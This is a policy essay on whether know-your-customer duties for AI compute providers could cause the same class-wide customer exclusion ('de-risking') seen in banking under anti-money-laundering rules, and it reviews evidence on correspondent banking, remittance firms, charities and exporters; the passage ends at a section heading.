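# De-risking in banking as a warning for know-your-customer duties on AI compute providers

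## Customer screening in banks and cloud computing, and the argument linking them

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a business to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks have had such duties for decades under laws against money laundering and terrorist finance. More recently, researchers, technology companies and governments have looked to the same model for compute providers, which are companies that rent out computing power, or compute, on the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems.

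Many banks responded to their know-your-customer duties by de-risking, which means ending or restricting business with a whole class of customers instead of assessing and managing the risk of each. If compute providers did the same, it would probably hurt small AI startups, as well as researchers and companies from countries that screening rules, or the people applying them, treat as higher risk. Whether providers would do so depends on why banks did it and on how closely a compute provider's position resembles a bank's.

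### What a bank must do

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. In the United States, these laws build on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970. Congress� passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001. According to Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI*, it expanded the 1970 law and required banks to identify their customers more thoroughly.

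Suppose a small coffee importer asks a bank for an account. The bank first identifies the company by collecting its name, registration and address, along with documents that confirm them.

The bank then looks for the beneficial owners, the people behind the company. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces these duties, counts as a beneficial owner anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. Without this step, a criminal could open the account through a shell company, which exists legally but has little or no business or assets of its own.

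The bank next asks what the account is for and what payments to expect, which for a coffee importer would include transfers to growers abroad. It then monitors the account and compares the activity with that answer. If the importer starts receiving large sums from companies with no visible connection to coffee, the bank has to find out why. If the explanation does not satisfy it, the bank reports the activity to FinCEN, which it can do on suspicion, without showing that a crime took place.

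Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add two requirements that apply throughout the sequence: the bank must assess how risky each customer is, and must apply "enhanced due diligence", meaning deeper checks, to the riskier ones. They report that US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry, and so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their money into smaller amounts across days or accounts, a practice called structuring. Compliance is now expensive. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022,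 and $274.1 billion worldwide.

### The risk-based approach

Under the risk-based approach, banks should judge each customer case by case, applying stricter checks to riskier customers and lighter checks to safer ones. The rules do not require banks to investigate every customer in depth, and no bank could. A resident who wants a basic account for a salary needs little more than an identity check, while a company whose ownership runs through three countries needs much more extensive checks.

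The principle comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989. FATF writes the international standard, a set of 40 recommendations, but it does not regulate banks. Countries adapt the standard to their circumstances in their own laws, which national regulators such as FinCEN enforce. FATF has amended the current text, FATF (2012), many times, most recently in June 2026.

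The division of labour lets the bank decide how deeply to check a given customer, but the bank remains answerable to a regulator who may review that decision years later, knowing how things turned out.

Nationality is an official factor in the assessment. FATF publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak safeguards and calls on its members to apply enhanced due diligence to entities from them, which means that banks examine these customers more closely. In August 2023 the high-risk list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A bank that turns such customers away without examining them is not applying enhanced due diligence, though outsiders can find it difficult to tell the two practices apart.

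In February 2025, FATF revised its first recommendation to require countries to allow and encourage simplified customer checks where the risk is lower. FATF said the change was meant to promote financial inclusion, as about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account (FATF, 2025).

### Renting compute

An advanced AI model needs data centres that hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Few developers can pay for such a data centre before they have a product to sell, and large operators can run one at a lower cost per chip than small operators can. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent computing capacity for these reasons. They usually do so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies servers, storage and networks, and the customer runs its own software on them remotely.

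Both large and small AI companies rent computing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. LlamaIndex, a startup that makes software for connecting language models to documents, operates at a far smaller scale. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, uses it as an example of a CoreWeave customer that cares about burst capacity, the ability to get many chips for a short time. Large and small customers rent the same kind of product but are worth very different amounts to the provider.

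The supply side has roughly three layers. Most of the hardware belongs to the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. (These are shares of ownership. Google, for example, keeps part of its fleet for its own AI work and rents out another part.)

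Neoclouds are newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known; others include Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. According to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), their revenue exceeded $25 billion in 2025, and their fourth-quarter revenue was more than triple that of a year earlier.

The last layer consists of resellers, which lease capacity from cloud companies and sell it on, often without owning any chips. By November 2026 they were finding it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, and some had started to buy hardware, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

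The layers overlap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Microsoft gets some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, and how Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave even though it owns an enormous fleet of chips. A data-centre operator's immediate customer may therefore be another provider, with the eventual user one or two contracts away.

A cloud provider charges by the chip-hour, so it knows how many chips each customer used and for how long. It can calculate an upper limit on the customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second and by the number of seconds. A customer who runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The real figure is lower, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Because this information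 comes from ordinary billing, Heim and Egan argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can both monitor and limit how much compute each customer uses.

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as training a large model or running a finished one. A provider cannot see much more without access to the customer's code and data, which it would need to learn what data went into a model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Many providers promise not to look, and some sell "confidential computing" services that make looking technically impossible. Providers can therefore easily collect a customer's statement of purpose but, as Egan and Heim concede, would have difficulty verifying it.

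### Why governments want providers to know their customers

The most pressing reason in Washington for screening compute customers is China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. For a long time those restrictions covered the physical chips but not renting access to them, so a Chinese company that could not buy the hardware could use it remotely in a data centre elsewhere. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole that a new rule closes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, wants to stop companies from circumventing the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim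 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data-centre operator can hardly tell whether the rule applies to it without knowing who its customers are and who owns them.

There are other motives for screening cloud customers. Criminals and foreign intelligence services rent American servers for hacking, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies collect identifying information from customers, much as banks do. Nover reports that the proposal was also aimed at foreign entities that train large AI models in ways that could harm national security. Some researchers also want governments to know who is building the most capable AI systems, both at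 home and abroad.

Giving the duty to providers has practical advantages. Governments already use private companies as go-betweens. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks watch for illicit money. Heim and colleagues cite both cases as precedents. A provider that rents out chips can also cut off a customer's access at any moment, whereas chips are hard to take back once exported.

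Egan and Heim modelled their proposed scheme directly on customer screening in banks. Providers could check a customer's company registration, directors and beneficial owners, including the owners' nationalities and home addresses. They could also check the purpose of the computing, any sub-tenants, and changes in use over time. Providers would compare customers with a "high-risk" profile and report any matches to the government. Possible signs of high risk include an owner based in a country of concern, a senior manager affiliated with a research institution there, and funding from an unclear source.

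They intended the scheme to apply only above a threshold of total computation, which they suggested setting at the level of models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. At that level, they expected it to affect only a few customers of a few large providers, all able to afford it. Heim and colleagues likewise expected only limited effects on competition, because their proposed measures would apply only to very large users. However, BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, lists cost as a drawback of customer checks in AI, since it could create barriers for some people and businesses.

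### The argument from banking

The worry is that some customers will lose access to compute even if the law allows providers to serve them. Two examples are a four-person startup with no trading history, funded by a handful of private investors abroad, and an Iranian doctoral student at a European university who wants thirty chips for a week. Each would take some effort to check and would bring in little revenue.

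1. AML duties led banks to drop whole classes of customers.
2. Banks did so because refusing a customer was cheaper than checking one, and because penalties fell only on serving the wrong customer, never on turning away the right one.
3. Duties to screen customers give compute providers similar incentives.
4. Customers whom a provider refuses lack equally good alternatives.
5. Therefore compute screening will shut out legitimate startups and researchers, unless safeguards change the incentives.

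The argument depends heavily on premise 2, which gives the reason for the banks' behaviour. If that reason is peculiar to banking, premise 1 could be entirely true and still provide no evidence about compute providers. Premise 4 is needed because the conclusion is about exclusion, and a startup that one provider refuses but another soon accepts has only been inconvenienced. The conclusion also covers only legitimate customers, because when a provider refuses a company that the law forbids it to serve, the rule is working as intended.

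Premise 1 is false if banks decided customer by customer, or if the same classes of customers lost their accounts just as often where AML duties had not tightened. Premise 2 is false if banks acted mostly for another reason, such as losing money on these customers even before the cost of any checks. Premise 3 is false if providers can check a small customer for a trivial sum, or if they face no serious penalty when they check in good faith and get it wrong. Premise 4 is false if customers whom one provider refuses can soon rent comparable chips elsewhere, at a similar price and on similar terms.

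## What counts as de-risking

Most account closures are not de-risking. McKenzie writes in *Debanking (and Debunking?)*, a column on the financial system, that a huge majority of people whose banks close their accounts against their will lose them over credit risk or operating cost, for instance because they keep overdrawing. Anyone testing whether anti-money-laundering (AML) duties led banks to drop whole classes of customers has to separate out those closures.

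### The official definitions

FATF (2014) described de-risking as financial institutions ending or restricting business with "clients or categories of clients" in order "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". This wording would cover a bank that dropped a single client, but FATF's criticism in the same statement was narrower. FATF objected to the "wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer" without serious attention to each customer's risk and precautions. It said this was incompatible with its standards, which require a bank to end a relationship only case by case, where the bank cannot reduce the risk of money laundering or terrorist finance. FATF (2015) extended the criticism to banks that drop entire countries.

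The US Treasury adopted a similar definition in its De-risking Strategy of April 2023. Rosenberg (2023) said in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* that de-risking occurs when institutions end or restrict relationships "indiscriminately with broad categories of customers" instead of analysing and managing the risk. Congress had used a wider definition in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which ordered the strategy. The law firm Davis Polk quotes both definitions in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*. The Act covers action against one customer as well as a category, and failing to start a relationship as well as ending one. Treasury's definition excludes "considered, risk-based decisions".

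FATF and the Treasury both count a firm as de-risking when it makes a decision about a class of customers without assessing them individually. The risk-based approach still allows a bank to treat a class with more suspicion, for example by putting every remittance firm on its high-risk list and examining them all closely. The bank is de-risking if it refuses a firm only because that firm is on the list.

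Whether a decision counts as de-risking depends on how the firm reached it, whatever its motive. FATF called it a misconception that de-risking is only an AML issue, and named profitability, capital rules, anxiety after the financial crisis and fear of reputational damage as other causes. Premise 1, that banks de-risked on a large scale, could therefore be true even if premise 2, that AML duties were the main reason, is false.

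New applicants are a slightly awkward fit because FATF and the Treasury both wrote about ending or restricting relationships. McKenzie objects to grouping refused applicants with customers who lose a long-held account, because losing an account does much more harm. That is a fair point about harm, but a firm can skip the assessment in either case. A startup looking for its first chips is an applicant, so the Act's wider wording is more useful for compute.

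### Decisions about one customer

Suppose the coffee importer cannot explain the large sums it receives from unknown companies, and the bank closes its account. This is not de-risking, even if the bank's judgment was wrong, because the bank assessed the customer before closing the account.

An outsider often cannot tell whether an account closure was de-risking. A US bank cannot legally disclose that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so a bank that closes an account because of one cannot say why. McKenzie says the letter to the customer may call the closure a "business decision". A bank that has dropped every firm in the customer's trade may send the same letter.

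Even when a bank does review the customer, the review may be brief. In the usual process, as McKenzie describes it, software flags a transaction, an analyst glances at a short summary, and if something seems irregular, the analyst writes a report of two or three pages. Banks file about four million of these reports a year. At many banks, after a second report on a retail customer, staff decide whether to keep the account, with little thought. Alvarez & Marsal's *US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking* (2026), a consultancy's guide for banks, describes a "three strikes" policy as common.

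A closure under such a policy is based on the customer's own transactions, so it is not a decision about a class, but it is hardly a serious assessment either. Congress's definition could cover it. The Treasury's does not, and Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* criticises the Treasury for leaving out superficial and arbitrary decisions about individuals. Over time, these closures can also have the same effect as excluding a class. If transfers to one country set off most of the alerts, a limit of two or three reports will gradually remove most of the customers who send money there, even though nobody at the bank decided to drop them as a group.

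A closure letter is therefore weak evidence for or against de-risking. Better evidence would be the bank's written policy, or a pattern of similar customers with clean records losing their accounts at about the same time.

Careful case-by-case decisions can also exclude a whole group. In 2012, during a famine in Somalia, US banks closed the accounts of Somali-American remittance companies. The banks said they could not manage the risk of sending money to a country with US-designated terrorist groups and weak financial supervision. If every bank had examined every company and honestly reached that view, no bank would have de-risked, but the companies would still have had no accounts. Just Security reports that the companies now rely mainly on cash couriers, and argues that the government's responsibility is greatest where banks find the risk unmanageable. Compute providers could likewise shut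 out a group of legitimate customers through individual decisions, so evidence that they do not de-risk would not prove that nobody loses access.

### Customers who cost more than they earn

Some customers would be unprofitable for a bank even if it had no duty to check them. When a bank drops these customers to avoid a loss, it is making a commercial exit that has little to do with the customers' risk. Banks also leave markets when their plans change. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *International perspectives on de-risking* cites a Financial Stability Board survey in which banks named changes in business strategy, along with profitability and costs, among the most relevant reasons for ending relationships with other banks.

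The difficult case is a bank that drops remittance firms because checking them costs more than they bring in. Suppose a corner shop that sends money abroad for its customers brings a bank $3,000 a year and costs $1,000 to serve, for a profit of $2,000. Enhanced due diligence costs another $5,000 a year and turns that profit into a $3,000 loss, so the bank closes the accounts of all such shops. If the shop had brought in only $800, the bank would have lost money on it even without the checks, and closing its account would have been a commercial exit.

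The Treasury accepts that banks differ in their capacity to manage risk, and its definition of de-risking excludes considered decisions. But this bank considered only the average cost of checking a remittance firm. It never found out whether this shop, perhaps with tidy records and a few dozen regular senders, could pass its checks for $1,500. The closure is therefore de-risking, even if the bank bears the shop no ill will and would lose money by acting otherwise. A bank that estimated the cost for each shop, and kept those that could cover it, would not be de-risking.

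McKenzie describes a similar practice in the US. Some banks have programmes for checking money services businesses, the category that includes remittance firms, but many do not. A bank without one intends to close the account of any such business it finds, and a shopkeeper can rarely prevent this by protesting that the business is legitimate. Financial technology companies in the same legal category have specialist staff who choose a suitable bank and negotiate the checks in advance. In practice, banks may therefore drop mainly the small businesses in the class they list as high-risk, rather than the whole class.

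"Profitability" as a reason for dropping customers covers both those who were never worth serving and those whom the checks made unprofitable. The Treasury named profitability as the primary cause of de-risking but counted the cost of AML compliance as part of it, and Davis Polk complains that this plays down the government's role. When a bank says it dropped a customer for lack of profit, that supports premise 2 only if the bank would have kept the customer without the checks.

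### Debanking

In late 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke about "debanking" on Joe Rogan's podcast and helped make it a US political issue. His firm, a16z, described it as a weapon that political actors or agencies can use against people or industries without due process. Cryptocurrency companies and their founders were at the centre of the complaints. McKenzie calls "debanking" an advocacy term for a cluster of behaviours, and notes that people in banking prefer words such as "offboarding" or "derisking" for much the same thing. This overlap has made the concepts harder to distinguish.

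The narrower political sense depends on the bank's motive. The White House's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025) defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disfavours the customer's lawful business for political reasons. As Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) points out, banks can still refuse customers over genuine credit or money-laundering risk, and the definition does not require them to decide customer by customer.

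So a bank can debank without de-risking, or de-risk without debanking. If it reviews an activist's account, finds nothing wrong and closes it out of dislike for the activist's politics, it has debanked the customer but not de-risked, because it assessed the customer individually. If it drops every remittance shop to save money on checks, it has de-risked without a political motive. If it drops a whole lawful industry without assessing individual customers because its managers object to the industry's politics, it has done both. Fear of bad publicity is harder to classify, because FATF lists reputational risk among the causes of de-risking, while US critics of debanking see it as a cover for political pressure.

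A compute provider with no opinion about its customers could still find it cheaper to refuse them than to check them. The argument from banking to compute therefore does not depend on hostility, and evidence that banks closed accounts for political reasons adds little support to premise 1.

### Required refusals and over-compliance

A bank must refuse an applicant once it has established that they are the person named on a sanctions list. The risk-based approach governs how banks handle customers whom the law lets them serve, and FATF said in 2015 that it does not displace "rules-based measures such as targeted financial sanctions".

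Over-compliance means refusing customers or transactions that the law allows, to reduce the risk of a violation. It often coincides with de-risking, for example when a bank refuses everyone from a country because a few people there are under sanctions. But a bank that investigates a single payment, concludes that it is lawful and blocks it anyway out of caution is over-complying without de-risking. If a bank drops remittance shops purely to save the cost of checks, that is de-risking but not over-compliance, because the bank's motive is not to avoid a violation.

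An overseas data centre might refuse all Chinese-owned tenants after the remote access rule of November 2026, even though the rule requires a licence only where such tenants get significant compute. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 such chips.

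A data centre must refuse a Chinese company that wants 5,000 of these chips if it cannot get a licence. It does not need a licence to serve a Chinese-owned startup that wants thirty, provided it has no other such tenants. If it refuses the startup without looking further, it is de-risking, because it has judged the startup by its class. It is also over-complying if it refuses in order to stay well within the rule. Even above the threshold, the law does not require outright refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, provides for case-by-case review of licence applications and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. A provider that turns a tenant away without applying for a licence has chosen to do so, perhaps sensibly if the application would cost more than the tenant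 would pay.

The threshold applies to a data centre, or to several linked ones, and the rule refers in some places to "companies" and in others to "an entity", so regulators might add all the Chinese-owned tenants together. If they do, a data centre that already rents 740 chips to such companies has a reason other than prejudice or haste to refuse the startup, because thirty more chips would take it over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest. An operator that caps the total number of chips it rents to Chinese-owned companies, and assesses applicants within that cap, is not de-risking.

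The date of a refusal also matters. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), export controls did not cover rented access before the rule, so on that reading they did not require earlier refusals of this kind. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of some past arrangements.

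### Exclusion that a government intends

The US government wants the remote access rule to keep a class of companies away from large amounts of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the restrictions "will undermine" these companies' ability to get it remotely. The bureau wants this because advanced AI models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

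This differs from de-risking in what the law requires of the firm, though it can look like de-risking by the state because officials have singled out a class by where its members have their headquarters. AML rules require a bank to manage the risk of its customers, and a bank that drops a whole class has not done so. When the Somali-American companies lost their accounts, the Treasury assured them that no agency had ordered or even wanted the closures. Rosenberg likewise listed the harms of de-risking as setbacks to US policy, such as pushing money out of regulated channels and hampering humanitarian aid. Someone who fully supports the fight against money laundering can therefore object to de-risking, because closing the accounts does nothing for the law's purpose.

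That objection does not apply when the government intended the refusal. If large Chinese companies can no longer rent thousands of chips, the rule is working. A critic has to argue against the policy itself, for example that it will not slow military AI, that it harms companies with no military ties, or that it is unjust to judge a company by where it is headquartered. A supporter can answer with the security reasons for the policy. How banks treated remittance shops is not relevant to that dispute.

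The warning does apply when providers refuse customers outside the class that the government chose. The licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of compute, not on the nationality of a startup's founders or of a student user. BIS also said it was committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and providers work against that aim when they turn away customers the rule doesn't cover.

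Officials may want more exclusion than they have written down. The White House order accuses bank regulators of pushing banks away from lawful industries that the regulators disfavoured, in "Operation Chokepoint". If officials privately encouraged data centres to refuse every tenant with a Chinese shareholder, those refusals would be intended too, but nobody would have published the policy or given reasons for it. The remote access rule, by contrast, is open to public comment for 60 days. An official who wants small tenants excluded as well could propose a lower threshold and defend it during that period.

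## Which customers banks dropped, and with what effect

Banks seldom announce that they have dropped a class of customers, so the evidence for premise 1 is mostly indirect. The most complete data are on correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of banks in other countries and give them access to foreign currencies. When the coffee importer pays a grower in Honduras, for example, its bank probably has no account at the grower's bank, but a correspondent that holds accounts for both can move the money. AML rules require the correspondent to check the banks it serves, known as respondents. If it drops a respondent, all of that bank's clients lose this route for payments abroad, even those with clean records.

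### Links between banks

Most banks send instructions for cross-border payments over a messaging network called SWIFT, so researchers can use these messages to count links between banks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) did this for 2011 to 2018. If a country's banks send payment messages to three American banks, that country has three "active correspondents" in the United States, and its total is the sum over all destinations. Worldwide, the number of active correspondents fell by 20 per cent. The number of corridors, or routes from one country to another that carry payment messages, fell from 10,800 to 9,800. Every region lost correspondents, with declines ranging from about 12 per cent in Northern America to about 30 per cent in Latin America.

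Between 2011 and the end of 2017, active correspondent banking relationships fell by 15.5 per cent across all currencies and by 23 per cent for dollar transactions. ABA Banking Journal's *Basel: Decline in Global Correspondent Banking Relationships Accelerates* (2018) takes these figures from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries. Relationships for euro payments also fell faster than average, so American enforcement alone may not explain the dollar decline.

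The retreat seems to have slowed since then. According to *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, the number of correspondent banking relationships fell by another 4 per cent in 2020, bringing the total loss since 2011 to about 25 per cent. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*, a trade-press article on dollar payments in 2026, also puts the loss at about a quarter, but for the period up to 2022. If both figures are right, the network shrank little between 2020 and 2022, though rounding could mask a drop of a few percentage points. The same article reports that the contraction slowed further in 2024 and 2025, while payments became more concentrated in a few large banks. Good public data for these years are scarce. When Frank Smets of the Bank for International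 Settlements presented the trend to central bank governors in October 2025, in *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), the series still ended in 2022.

Bankers in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, however, told a recent industry event that they feared de-risking was accelerating after the sanctions on Russia, according to GTR's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite*. GTR's *The new iron curtain* describes banks in the former Soviet region that had obtained dollars through a Russian bank and lost that access after 2022. Some of these losses follow directly from sanctions, so not all of them are de-risking in the sense used here.

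A fall in the number of correspondent links does not prove de-risking either. Rice and von Peter checked whether banks had merged, or had opened their own foreign branches and stopped needing correspondents. They found little sign that either explained the fall, since most large mergers came before 2012 and banks' foreign networks had not grown enough to replace the lost links. But SWIFT's figures would look the same if correspondents had reviewed each respondent carefully and dropped only those with poor controls. Knowing which countries lost the most links helps distinguish that from de-risking.

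### Countries with a bad name, and small ones

Rice and von Peter compared how many active correspondents a large set of countries lost between 2012 and 2018. The average country lost 24 per cent. Countries that FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than otherwise similar countries, while a short time on FATF's monitoring list had little or no effect. A country that scored 20 points worse on the index of perceived corruption lost about 4 per cent more. Growth and trade reduced the losses. Years under US sanctions made no clear difference, and some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents.

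Rice and von Peter conclude that the retreat was "not indiscriminate", and a defender of AML rules could take this as a sign that the risk-based approach was working. Respondents in badly supervised countries probably are riskier on average. But in 2015 FATF objected to banks dropping entire countries, and a country is a class of customers. The data are by country, so nobody can tell from them whether a well-run bank in a listed country kept its correspondents while a careless neighbour lost them. They show that a respondent's location mattered a great deal, but not whether banks reviewed respondents carefully or at all.

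Small countries lost about the same share of their correspondents as large ones, but they had fewer to begin with. In Belize, a well-known case, only two of nine banks had kept correspondent links with full services, Erbenova and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund reported in *The Withdrawal of Correspondent Banking Relationships* (2016). Rice and von Peter used records of deposits between banks to estimate which countries could still pay each other, directly or through other countries. Of 214 countries and territories, eight could not receive payments even through two intermediaries, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. The records are incomplete because they omit deposits between two countries when neither reports to the Bank for International Settlements.

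Total isolation of this kind was rare. Senders could reach the receiving country directly in at least 14 per cent of country pairs, through one other country in another 74 per cent, and through two in 6 per cent. The Bank for International Settlements' *New correspondent banking data* reports that most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active relationships in 2018. Losing a fifth of its correspondents might have little effect on a country that starts with 125. Rice and von Peter also cite a World Bank study of eight emerging economies, which found limited wider economic damage because local banks and money-transfer companies managed with fewer, if costlier, correspondents. However, UNCTAD's *Correspondent banking relationships and trade* (2024), a policy brief from the UN's trade and development body, reports that the decline makes trade harder for the least developed countries, landlocked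 developing countries and small island states.

### Remittance firms and charities

Data on links between banks do not cover non-bank customers. The main sources on these customers are surveys and a few well-documented cases.

One of two World Bank surveys in 2015 asked regulators and banks about correspondent relationships. TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking?* (2016), a trade-press article, gives the headline result that nearly 75 per cent of banks had seen these relationships decline. That figure applies only to the 20 large international banks surveyed. Among about 170 local and regional banks, it was closer to 60 per cent. These percentages measure how many banks reported a decline, not how many relationships each one lost, so they do not conflict with the smaller fall in the SWIFT data.

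The other survey asked governments, banks and 82 money-transfer companies about remittances, the money that migrants send home. It found that 28 per cent of the companies reported that they could no longer get banking services, as did 45 per cent of the agents who work for such companies, often small shops. Companies that had just lost their accounts had more reason to respond, so the true shares may have been lower. Still, the gap between companies and agents fits McKenzie's account, in which banks mainly drop the small businesses in a class of customers.

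In the best-known case, Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses in Britain in 2013 that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest remittance firm serving Somalia, where remittances came to more than a quarter of national income. Most other large British banks had already stopped serving such firms. Dahabshiil went to court, and in November 2013 a judge in London ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial, because the firm had an arguable case under competition law. The two sides settled in April 2014, before the trial.

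Barclays argued that some firms in the sector lacked proper checks against crime, which was probably true. But Dahabshiil was a large and established company, and Barclays gave it notice in the same round as some 250 other firms. When similar customers lose their accounts at the same time, it usually suggests that the bank judged them as a class. It doesn't prove this, because a bank can raise its standards for a whole sector and still assess each firm against them.

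Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, found that remittances between Australia and both Somalia and five Asian countries fell during 2014 and 2015, and attributed the declines to de-risking, according to Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*.

American charities that work abroad had transfers delayed more often than they lost accounts. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), a report for the Charity & Security Network, Eckert, Guinane and Hall surveyed a random sample of 305 such organisations. Two thirds had trouble with banks. The most common complaint was delayed wire transfers (37 per cent), followed by higher fees (33 per cent) and unusual requests for documents (26 per cent). Only about 6 per cent had lost an account, and 10 per cent had been unable to open one. Transfers to all parts of the world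 were affected, not just those to war zones, and smaller organisations fared worse.

Most of the two-thirds figure does not measure de-risking, though advocates often quote it as evidence. A bank that asks a charity for more documents is managing the risk, as the rules intend, even if it does so clumsily. If de-risking means only refusing service, between 10 and 16 per cent of the charities experienced it, depending on how many both lost an account and failed to open another, and some of those refusals may have had individual reasons. That is a serious problem for the charities concerned, but it falls far short of banks abandoning the sector. The survey is better evidence than most because it used a random sample instead of collecting complaints.

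Many remittance firms lost banking altogether, whereas the typical charity kept its account but faced delays and paperwork. The claim that banks dropped whole classes of customers is therefore fair for some Somali remittance firms but exaggerated for charities.

### Exporters that lost their route abroad

The most careful study of the effects, *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023), examines exporters that no bank had accused of anything. It covers Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. The researchers surveyed 23 local banks to learn when each had lost correspondent banks, and mapped the banks' branches. They then matched each exporter in a town where at least one bank had lost a correspondent with a similar exporter, in the same country and industry, in a town where no bank had yet lost one. The matched sample contained 23,751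 firms.

The two groups of firms had developed in much the same way before the losses but diverged afterwards. Firms in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than their counterparts in the year of the loss, and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Two years after the loss, their export revenue was 53 per cent lower, including firms that had stopped exporting. They made up some of the lost revenue by selling more at home, but their total sales still fell. Their employment was 3.3 per cent lower within a year and 11.8 per cent lower after four.

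These effects are surprisingly large, given that a bank may have lost only one of several correspondents. The researchers' later estimates are smaller in one respect. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade*, a 2024 column by Borchert and De Haas published by IPP Media, compared firms according to whether their own main bank had lost a correspondent. The chance of exporting was 19.8 percentage points lower after four years, compared with 35.2 in the earlier estimate. Export revenue was 57 per cent lower. The firms hit hardest were smaller and younger ones, which found it hard to switch banks, and those whose bank had few correspondents to begin with. The paper has since been accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies* as *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, and its abstract reports that some firms closed.

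The direction of the effect has stayed the same through every change of method, which is a good reason to believe it. Its size is much less certain, because only 23 banks supplied information on lost correspondents and fewer firms are available for comparison by the fourth year. One of the two statistical methods in the 2023 version also found small differences between the groups before any bank lost a correspondent, which a perfectly fair comparison would not show.

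Borchert and colleagues also looked for the damage in national trade figures. They compared trade in 17 countries in emerging Europe in the twelve months before and after June 2014, when US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas a record sum. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in countries that had lost many correspondents than in those that had lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. They concede this comparison is less clean than the one between firms, since countries that lose many correspondents may differ in other ways.

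The exporters provide slightly indirect evidence about premise 1. The correspondent banks had dropped other banks, and the exporters were customers of those banks, so nobody had classed the exporters as risky or assessed them at all. The study therefore measures how losing a correspondent link harms legitimate businesses further down the chain, whatever the correspondent's reason for leaving.

### Payments that kept growing

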